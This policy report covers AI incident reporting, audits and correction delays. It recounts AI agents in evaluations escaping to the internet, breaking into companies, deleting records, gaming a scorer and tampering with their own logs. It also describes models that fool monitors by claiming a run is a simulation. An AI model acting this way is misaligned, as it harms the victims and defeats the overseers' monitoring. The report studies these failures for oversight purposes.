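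Anthropic's explanation changed as well. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet. In CalMatters' transcript of the August hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Anthropic manager Kyla Guru says that no customer data was affected. The September account describes Claude downloading user data in bulk from one of the companies it attacked, and deleting records. Guru may have meant Anthropic's own customers.

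OpenAI's first account also needed correcting. In July the company thought its agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to their exercises. The investigators found that the agents could already produce the answers, and were mostly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. These examples suggest that a report filed within 15 days will often be wrong about the cause. SB 53 lets developers amend a report when they learn more, but doesn't require them to.

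Anthropic's search also shows the value of telling other companies about incidents. If OpenAI had only sent California a confidential report, Anthropic would probably not have started searching two days later. California's SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records. Officials may pass them to legislators, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, and from January 2027 they must produce an annual summary without names. The law does not provide for hazard alerts like those NASA issues from its confidential reports.

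Other developers may have similar incidents in their logs. KQED points out that a company's models may have escaped even if it has said nothing, since no law requires it to tell the public.

### Reports that nobody files

Medicine has measured under-reporting better than most fields, because researchers can follow patients or read their records and compare the side effects they find with those that doctors report. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006). In the median study, 94 per cent of side effects went unreported.

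Doctors usually have little to gain from hiding a side effect, but they may still not report it because they don't connect a patient's rash with a new drug or are too busy to fill in a form. AI developers face the same difficulties and also have a reputation to protect, so they are unlikely to voluntarily report a much larger share of their incidents than doctors do of side effects.

A reporting system can work even when most cases go unreported, if the harm is common enough. If a drug injures 1,000 people and doctors report 6 per cent of the cases, the authorities receive 60 reports and may well notice a pattern. If a new kind of AI failure has happened ten times, the same reporting rate would more likely than not produce no reports. Under-reporting is therefore most damaging for the rare, early events that regulators most need to hear about.

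AI medical devices are already subject to compulsory reporting. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and colleagues examined how the US Food and Drug Administration monitors about 950 of these devices. They concluded that the agency's system wasn't good enough to assess the devices' safety. One difficulty is that some failures are hard to recognise. Nurses can see that a pump has stopped, but a radiologist may not notice if differences between the hospital's patients and those in the training data have made software slightly worse at finding tumours.

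Public databases are meant to fill the gaps, but they depend heavily on the press. The AI Incident Database collects accounts of harm and near harm from journalism, academic work and official investigations, and editors approve what users submit. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) used 815 of its incidents and 3,805 reports, nearly five per incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a similar monitor that searches reputable news media.

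An incident is much more likely to enter a press-based database if it makes a good story. Several outlets covered a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear repellent and put 24 Amazon workers in hospital. No journalist will write about a loan applicant whom software wrongly rejects if neither the applicant nor the bank notices the mistake. Anthropic's incidents couldn't have appeared in such a database before the company published them, because even the victims Anthropic reached were unaware of them.

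The database's editors also match each new report to an existing incident by hand, so patterns take longer to find as reports accumulate. Russo and colleagues built a tool that ranks the most likely matches by comparing the meaning of the texts. It could save the editors time, but it can't find incidents that nobody wrote about.

Companies' automated monitors miss incidents too. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, such as engineers and customers, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7 per cent in other cloud services. Monitors caught the rest. The researchers attribute the difference partly to how new the AI services were, with nearly half still in development or preview. Engineers had also adapted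 many of the monitors from other kinds of software. A monitor can easily count failed requests but has more trouble recognising a fluent wrong answer, so users often reported those.

These figures come from one company, and many of the incidents were slow responses or failed deployments that posed no danger to the public. The figures also leave out any incident that both people and monitors missed. Even so, they suggest that regulators shouldn't rely only on what a developer's software detects. In California, members of the public can report incidents through the same confidential portal as developers, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. But the law doesn't require officials to review the public's reports, only the developers'.

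### The cost of false alarms

A lower threshold would capture more of the events that matter, along with many that don't. Suppose a developer's systems record 10,000 anomalies a month, such as an agent opening an unexpected file or trying a blocked connection. Ten of them are real precursors, early signs of something that could do serious harm. The developer uses a filter that flags 90 per cent of the real precursors (its sensitivity) and correctly dismisses 99 per cent of the harmless anomalies (its specificity).

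Real precursors flagged: 10 × 0.90 = 9

False alarms: 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100

The filter wrongly flags only 1 per cent of harmless anomalies, but there are 999 of them for every precursor. Staff therefore have to read about 109 alerts to find nine precursors, so about one alert in twelve is real.

Raising the specificity to 99.9 per cent would cut the false alarms to about ten, but that usually means making the filter stricter, which may cause it to miss more precursors. Alternatively, a second filter as accurate as the first would reduce the 109 alerts to about eight real precursors and one false alarm.

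This calculation assumes that the two filters make mistakes independently, but they may not. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the malicious software package. Claude had reasoned that it was in a simulation, and the monitors accepted this claim. A second monitor reading the same reasoning could easily make the same mistake.

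The first stage of Anthropic's wider search flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts, or 1.9 per cent, for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those, and the search ended with the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, which involved seven runs. That is more than 1.3 million flagged transcripts for each run that mattered, far too many for people to read. False alarms are much less of a problem for ordinary faults, probably because outages are far more common than precursors of a disaster. Chen and colleagues found false-alarm rates of 11.0 per cent for Microsoft's AI services and 3.8 per cent for its other services.

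False alarms can also weaken the response to a real one. On 27 June OpenAI's monitoring tool correctly raised an alert, and staff traced it to the message board but let the evaluation continue. Whatever the staff's reasons, people who see eleven harmless alerts for every real one will tend to expect the next one to be harmless.

This suggests that developers should filter and check anomalies before sending them to a regulator, but it isn't a good argument against near-miss reporting itself. A law that required companies to report every anomaly would bring in 10,000 reports a month from this one company, almost as many as NASA receives from all of American aviation. If companies sent only their alerts, a hundred companies like this one, with 109 alerts each, would produce about the same total. If staff checked the alerts first and sent only the real precursors, nine per company, the total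 would be 900 reports a month, which a modest office could read.

Regulators could also tolerate some false alarms. Very few of the reports NASA receives lead to an alert, so one real precursor in every twelve reports would be a high rate by comparison. However, the regulator would need enough analysts, which NASA has not always had.

The drawback of filtering by the developer is that the developer decides what to dismiss. In the example, the filter leaves one real precursor among nearly 9,900 dismissed anomalies. An inspector who picked 100 of these at random would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding it. The inspector would learn more by planting realistic precursors in the data, without telling the staff, and counting how many the filter catches.

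Mature high-risk industries formally use near misses to detect danger, but no widely adopted system does this for AI, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. Arnold and Llerena suggest quick notice for the few events that need an urgent response, and periodic reports for many of the others. They would let companies combine reports and remove names, so that a company isn't worse off for monitoring carefully. A monthly report could also include how many anomalies the company recorded, flagged and confirmed, which would help officials tell whether a rise in incidents came from more dangerous models, heavier use or closer monitoring. Under a rule like this, OpenAI would have had to report the message board and the unauthorised internet access in early June, about five weeks before its agents reached Hugging Face.

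## Do AI audits find what is wrong?

Auditors can look for problems without waiting for a company to report them, so audits could fill many of the gaps that incident reporting leaves, but so far they have filled only some. New York's law on hiring software has produced very few published audits. Large online platforms in Europe commission audits every year, but they choose and pay the auditors. Outsiders have learned the most about frontier developers when the developers gave them access, on terms the developers largely set.

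### Hiring software in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is the longest-running audit mandate for AI. Employers that use an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. They must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones.

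The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group. This is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group the tool selects most often. If a tool passes 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 28 ÷ 40, or 0.7. American employment regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law. The audit also doesn't have to cover age or disability, or test whether the tool picks people who can do the job.

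For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for these audits at 391 employers. Only 18 employers had posted an audit report, and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. The law covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and each employer decides whether its own software does so. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer with no posted audit is ignoring the law, has no such tool, or has decided that its tool doesn't count.

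Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have chosen not to publish them.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints, but rejected applicants seldom know that software played a part. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller found that the department had received only two complaints. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

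The Comptroller's review checked the department's work, much as the back-checks in Gujarat checked the work of factory auditors. It showed that the department found few violations largely because of how it had looked for them. The review didn't test the hiring tools, so nobody knows how many of them are biased.

### Online platforms in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, gives companies less room to exempt themselves. Services that the European Commission designates as having more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Auditors check whether the service meets its duties under the Act, including assessing the risks from its recommendation and moderation systems. The Act forbids audit fees that depend on the result. It also bars auditors from selling related services to the platform in the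 year before or after the audit.

Platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024. Large accounting and consulting firms did much of the work, including EY for Google and Meta and FTI Consulting for X. Holistic AI, a specialist company, audited Wikipedia. The auditors concluded that platforms were meeting most of the duties they examined, often with suggested improvements, but they also recorded failures. Some gave no conclusion on duties the Commission was already investigating, where an independent opinion might have been most useful.

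Two papers predicted problems before the first reports came out. In *Taming the Few* (2021), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned that a handful of very large platforms would be valuable clients, and that auditors might come to depend on them. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), Petros Terzis, Michael Veale and Noëlle Gaumann predicted that traditional audit firms would take over the field and standardise it, at the expense of researchers' more inventive methods. The first round of audits supports the prediction that traditional firms would get the work. It provides little evidence of whether the auditors were too lenient, because nobody measured the same things independently.

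The European audits still have an advantage over New York's. A platform can't avoid an audit by deciding that the law doesn't cover it, and a platform that fails must explain within a month what it will do. But auditors have to judge whether a company assessed a risk properly when there is little agreement on what a proper assessment looks like. Power's warning about audits that check paperwork applies strongly here, because it is much easier to confirm that a risk assessment exists than that it is right.

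### METR's reviews of Anthropic

No law in force has required an outside audit of a frontier developer, so outsiders learn about the inside of these companies mostly through voluntary arrangements. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit, has done much of the work under these arrangements. According to its website, it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have also given it access to models and free tokens, the units in which companies sell model use. METR has been reluctant to call itself an auditor, but it examines companies' claims from outside and publishes its conclusions.

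Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low as of 15 July. Misalignment means a model's pursuit of aims that its developers didn't intend. The report claims that the models probably can't do much harm covertly, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would cause little harm, and that severe misalignment in everything a model does is very unlikely. It adds that the expected harm from severe misalignment confined to certain situations is also small, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the remaining risk.

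METR reviewed this argument in October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and consider their review "relatively lightweight" (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage, but it removed nothing. After hearing from the company, the reviewers adjusted some wording and improved the method of an experiment without changing any of their conclusions.

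The reviewers agreed that the risk was low, but unlike the report, they attributed this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They also weren't confident that the report's methods would have reliably detected a high risk. If they are right about why the risk is low, it will rise as the models improve, unless something else improves too.

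The fullest account of their reasons outside the review is *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, an article on a Japanese news site (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic had used a benchmark of covert abilities to estimate whether a model could evade the company's internal monitoring. METR thought the benchmark was a poor proxy for this because it missed tactics such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate. Models had since used such tactics in real incidents. Some incidents also fitted the description of severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations, which Anthropic had argued was unlikely to do much harm. METR took these incidents as a reason to doubt that whole line of argument.

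Anthropic had also cut examples from the public version of the report that showed worrying behaviour by earlier models and how the monitoring had responded. After reading them in the internal version, METR concluded that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. It also raised its estimate of the risk that a model would sabotage safety research in either of two ways. It recommended that Anthropic publish four of the removed items, and that people attack the monitoring system from end to end to look for gaps. It also wanted Anthropic to consider how AI might undermine the company's own decisions about safety.

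METR's review found weak reasoning behind a conclusion that was probably right. Anyone who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic would have missed most of these weaknesses. The reviewers could find them because they had the unedited text, but they didn't investigate Anthropic's systems themselves, so they could find gaps in the argument much more easily than facts that Anthropic had left out.

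METR had already influenced one of these reports. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of using AI to automate AI research. Anthropic planned changes, and METR issued an updated review that took them into account. METR expected the company to make similar changes to the public version.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR had much more access for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangements. METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, and used most of the free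 tokens it received to analyse the data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR still lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Different ways of analysing the benchmark scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR thought the lower figure with other developers included could mean either that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models or that its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

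Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any information that wasn't already public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to state its broadest conclusions about risk, reveal that Anthropic had redacted material, and publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

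Anthropic's reason may be sincere. Details of how a company has sped up its research would interest its competitors, and a faster race would leave everybody with less time for safety work. But METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. A second opinion would be most useful on these points, because another expert might read the evidence differently, but the public has to trust METR's judgement.

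A companion document shows what private access can add. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had seen both the public and private versions of the report, which Brinsa (2026) compares in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speed-up. It thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed twofold.

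METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement may have been accurate, but readers of the public report could not have known that Anthropic had privately expressed more doubt about how close it was to an important threshold.

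Some critics don't think METR can act as a serious check on Anthropic. In September, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argued that METR has too few staff, too little independence, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre where some of those employees also have desks. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

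METR's later reviews are some evidence against the charge that it would go easy on friends, since it publicly criticized Anthropic's reasoning in a document the company could have vetoed. They don't settle the question, because nobody can compare them with what a more distant auditor would have written. The objection about authority is stronger. A company can decline to renew a voluntary arrangement, and an evaluator that wants to return next year knows this even if it never takes a fee.

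### The terms of the OpenAI investigation

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to events in the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July.

Those dates cover the break-in, but not the warning signs staff noticed in May or the agents' later intrusion into one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

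The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem, or whether it had acted properly on what it knew at the time. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the investigators had done a good job but had hardly discussed "OpenAI's organizational failures" in their report.

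Within those limits, the investigation was valuable. The investigators corrected OpenAI's account of why the agents had attacked Hugging Face, and established that the agents had tampered with their logs. The narrow scope may also have had sound practical reasons, since a small team that had to publish within weeks couldn't examine everything. But under the agreement, outsiders could study only the agents' behaviour, including what the feedback loop's sensors should have picked up. They couldn't study the company's behaviour, including why the people who saw the signals allowed the tests to continue.

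OpenAI also chose whether an investigation would happen. A company with more to hide could have refused, and California could not have required one under SB 53.

### What an auditor can see

Access determines what kinds of failure an auditor can find. At a minimum, an auditor can send a model questions and read the answers, as any customer can, and this is enough to find some failures. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a California bill, describes how Twitter users noticed in 2020 that the site's image-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones, and women over men, which tests later confirmed. The users didn't need to see the code because the failure was common and visible in the results.

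Rare failures are much harder to find by asking questions. Suppose a model fails in a proportion p of cases and an auditor runs n independent tests. The chance that the auditor sees no failure is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model passes n tests without a failure, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, that limit is about one in 1,000. A model used a million times a day could still fail almost 1,000 times daily. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the auditor would need about three million tests without a failure.

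Serious events can be much rarer than that. The incidents Anthropic found in its own records involved only seven runs among about 481 million transcripts. An auditor who repeated such runs at random would need roughly 200 million of them for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one incident. An auditor who knew which conditions to recreate would need far fewer, but nobody knew those conditions before the search. Anthropic found the incidents by reading records of past runs, which an auditor with only a customer's access can't do.

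Models may also behave differently when someone is testing them. Anthropic says one limitation of its own assessment is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues explain that auditors who can inspect a model's internal workings can search for failures directly, trace how they arise, and retrain the model slightly to bring out abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal. METR tried an intermediate level of access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it their most capable internal models and the models' raw written reasoning. The public usually sees neither, so this arrangement could reveal risks in models that companies were using internally but hadn't released.

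Casper and colleagues also argue for access to material outside the model, such as documents, training data and internal test results. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, had this kind of access when it reviewed Anthropic's February report. SecureBio reports that it received the unedited chapter on chemical and biological weapons and 110 pages of further material, and that Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very small for known weapons, and low but quite uncertain for new ones.

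A company chooses what goes into its documents, so an auditor can test the reasoning in them but may not know what is missing, as Boeing's paperwork for the 737 MAX illustrated. An auditor with access like an employee's can open systems without requesting a particular file, watch training and monitoring as they happen, and talk to the engineer who thought something looked odd. At OpenAI in late May, an auditor with this access might have heard about the message board from the staff who had seen it, but might not have understood its significance any better than they did.

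### What the developers promised

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same first step. Under Amodei's proposal, which SE Gyges quotes, the evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. He compared them to the supervisors financial regulators place inside large banks.

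In October, Anthropic began to do what it had promised. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work inside the company. According to 春夏冬, six METR employees received company equipment, desks, and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment. The six must keep their work separate from that of other METR staff.

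Evaluators can't see customer data, legally privileged material, or details of the internal structure of Anthropic's models. Anthropic says it withholds those details because evaluators may also work with its competitors, and because a model's structure usually has little relevance to its risks. Staff can approve exceptions when it is relevant. Excluding privileged material could keep evaluators from seeing what a company learns after an accident, because a company that expects a lawsuit may ask its lawyers to run the internal investigation, which could make the findings privileged.

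Anthropic now sorts evaluators into three levels. At the lowest, Anthropic chooses what information evaluators get and must approve what they publish. At the middle level, evaluators see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require them to remove certain agreed types of information, but they can say publicly whether they think a removal was justified. METR, at the highest level, has similar publication rights and much wider access. Anthropic still makes the final decision on whether a passage falls into one of the agreed types, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) also reports that the company retains authority over some redactions.

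This is an improvement on a right to veto the whole document, but METR's autumn reviews don't show how well it works. The October review came from people who had started under the earlier terms. Anthropic could still redact anything that wasn't public from the two November documents, a much broader right than it describes for its highest level of access. The first useful test will come when METR wants to publish something that embarrasses Anthropic and that the company considers confidential.

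The bank comparison also holds only in part. A bank can't dismiss the supervisors in its offices, because they answer to a public authority with legal powers, while METR's access depends on a contract with the company it examines.

Paying for evaluations is another difficulty. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they examine or depend on it financially. But it has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and, 春夏冬 reports, pays for that work directly. Anthropic and Accenture also each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on testing, safeguards and related work. Anthropic says the money for evaluators should eventually come from a pooled fund or from government, but neither source exists yet. In the meantime, it is discussing trials in which METR and other nonprofits would pay for part of their own work. That would protect their independence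 from Anthropic, but it would limit the work to what donors will fund.

### The audits to come

Several governments and companies now plan to make outside audits routine. The Gujarat experiment suggests that it matters who selects and pays the auditor and who checks the result.

| Measure | Who selects? | Who pays? | Who checks the auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | The company | Not yet clear |
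| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | The developer | The developer | State officials can read the audit reports |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Any company that wants an audit | Normally that company | The state can suspend or remove auditors from its register |
| Draft Great American AI Act | The developer, from licensed auditors | The developer | A federal centre reviews results and can revoke licences |

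The White House accord will take effect first. Leading AI companies signed these voluntary commitments in September, pledging to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before anyone has settled an important part of what the auditors should check. A company could satisfy the pledge by hiring a team like METR's or one that examines it much less thoroughly.

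Illinois has made a firmer commitment. Its law applies to developers of large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a company can't exempt itself by deciding that its product doesn't count, as employers in New York can. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the auditor must have access to all reasonably necessary material for each annual audit. The auditor's report must describe any significant departure from the law, assess the developer's internal controls, explain the methods used and disclose conflicts of interest. The state's Attorney General and emergency management agency can obtain the report, and the developer must publish a summary.

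But in Illinois the developer hires the auditor, and the law doesn't require anyone to repeat the auditor's tests. Much of the auditor's job is to check whether the developer has followed a safety framework that the developer wrote, so a developer that made vague promises could pass more easily than one that made ambitious ones. Disclosing conflicts of interest helps readers judge a report, but in Gujarat everyone knew who was paying the auditors, and the false readings continued.

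California has started with the auditors instead. SB 813 creates a commission to write two sets of standards, one for compliance with state law and a stricter one for safety. It also lets the state recognise especially capable auditors as independent verification organisations, which can assess systems against the safety standards. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors and rules on their independence. Governor Newsom confirms that both are now law and says he has ordered agencies to speed up the work.

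The threat of removal is the most promising part of this plan. Under the version of SB 813 that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July, the grounds for suspending auditors or ending their registration include misleading reports, conflicts of interest and poor records. An auditor who could lose every client in California for covering up one client's problems has a reason to be honest. But the threat only works if someone discovers the misleading report, and Gujarat's pollution board also had the power to strike off dishonest auditors. SB 813 provides for an annual review of standards, but the committee's analysis describes no routine re-testing of audited systems.

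Neither California law requires developers to have an audit, which is the larger gap. The committee notes that earlier versions of SB 53, a law on companion chatbots and a bill on AI in health care all contained audit requirements that lawmakers later removed. Business groups opposing another bill argued that an AI auditing profession scarcely existed, and that auditors first needed common standards, certification and penalties for misconduct. Their objection was reasonable, but it also suits companies that would prefer no audit, because the profession is unlikely to grow while nobody has to hire auditors. The two laws at least remove that objection. In November, the group that Newsom had asked for recommendations proposed mandatory independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use, which would create demand for auditors if the state adopts it.

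The California Chamber of Commerce had a different objection to SB 813. It doubted that a commission of seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI to set standards for all of them. The bill's author agreed to amendments, and the committee suggested that specialist working groups could draft the standards. Two of the original seven seats were for businesses that develop or use AI. Their knowledge would be useful, but companies subject to audits would also help decide what auditors look for.

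The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that two members of Congress released in June, would combine much of what Illinois and California do separately. Large developers would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation twice a year and give it unredacted material. Auditors would judge whether a developer's framework was adequate, not only whether the developer had followed it. A federal centre would license the auditors, review their results, and refer problems to the Attorney General. Developers would still choose among the licensed firms.

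None of these measures includes the random assignment, central funding and repeat tests that worked in Gujarat. Anthropic itself proposed part of this in June, in a policy framework that calls for public or pooled funding and for evaluators to report on whether a company's redactions were appropriate. Repeating some tests would be an easier first step than random assignment, because it needs only one other competent team. Illinois officials will already have the audit reports and could commission such a check on a few of them each year, if the state had the right to test the developer's models.

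## How long has correction taken?

Audits and incident reports don't fix a problem until somebody acts on them. OpenAI withdrew a faulty version of ChatGPT within five days in 2025, while the Australian government took more than four years to stop using a faulty method of calculating welfare debts.

The delay between the start of a harm and a correction that takes effect has four parts. The first, from occurrence to detection, ends when somebody recognises that something is wrong. The second, from detection to report, ends when the information reaches a body that could act on it. The third, from report to decision, ends when that body orders or agrees to a correction. The fourth, from decision to effect, ends when the correction changes what happens to people. Each part needs a different remedy. Better monitoring speeds up detection, for example, but does nothing for a complaint that has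 waited two years for an official's decision.

| Case | Occurrence to detection | Detection to report | Report to decision | Decision to effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | 2 days | Hours | 1 day | 2 days | 5 days |
| Cruise robotaxis, October 2023 | Hours | 10 days | 11 days | Same day | 22 days |
| Waymo on freeways, November 2026 | Not published | Not published | Not published | Same day | 6 days |
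| Grok's sexualised images, early 2026 | Days | About a week | 1 week | 5 days, for a partial fix | About 3 weeks |
| Robodebt, Australia, from 2015 | 17 months | Weeks | 35 months | At once for new debts, 8 months for refunds | 52 to 60 months |
| Dutch childcare benefits, Eindhoven case, from 2014 | Weeks | Weeks | About 5 years | About a month | Over 5 years |

Some of these dates are approximate, and the correction time can vary a great deal depending on which starting date is used, as in the Waymo and Grok cases.

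### Corrections within weeks

OpenAI began releasing its over-flattering update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025. The company writes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some expert testers had told it beforehand that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Other tests looked good, including a trial with a small number of users, so OpenAI went ahead. Users soon noticed the flattery and posted examples online. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the standing instructions it gives the model, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. No regulator had to intervene. OpenAI ran the model on its own computers and had an older version ready, so the correction took little effort.

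Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had a more serious accident and a slower correction. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. Staff tried to show the officials the full video, but a poor internet connection probably disrupted it, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

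California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, said it learned of the dragging from another agency. It received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, effective immediately. Cruise already had the video, but nearly half of the 22 days passed before the DMV received it.

The DMV acted faster against Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo car tried to get round highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*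 reports that Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in every other market, although the order covered only California.

Waymo said the construction zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. The DMV could still act because it had concluded that the cars posed an "imminent hazard".

But the six-day figure understates how long correction took. Waymo cars had also driven into construction zones on 18 May, and KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* quotes the DMV as saying that the November incidents followed earlier "restrictions and corrective actions". TechCrunch reported in June that Waymo was recalling nearly 4,000 robotaxis to keep them out of such zones. Counting from May, the problem had lasted 177 days when the DMV imposed its November restriction. Both responses were quick, but the first correction didn't prevent the November incidents. The DMV will lift the new restriction only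 when Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, so the DMV has a chance to test the next correction before the cars return.

### A correction that crossed borders

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, often generated the images and posted them publicly. They showed women, and sometimes children, in bikinis, underwear or sexual poses.

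French ministers referred the images to prosecutors on 2 January 2026, and India gave X 72 hours to respond to a demand for action. On 9 January X limited image generation by Grok's public account to paying subscribers. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so on 11 January. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on 12 January. On 14 January X said it had stopped the account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and California's attorney general opened an investigation. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January.

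The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December. At that rate, each day of delay added more than 270,000 images. X could stop Grok from making more but couldn't retrieve copies that people had saved.

Even the 14 January fix was incomplete. Reuters reporters tested Grok afterwards with photographs of themselves and colleagues, and it still produced sexualised images when they told it the person hadn't consented. The three weeks in the table are therefore the time to a partial correction. As with Waymo, there had been an earlier warning. In May 2025, more than seven months before the flood of images, the news site 404 Media reported that Grok would undress women in photographs down to their underwear on request.

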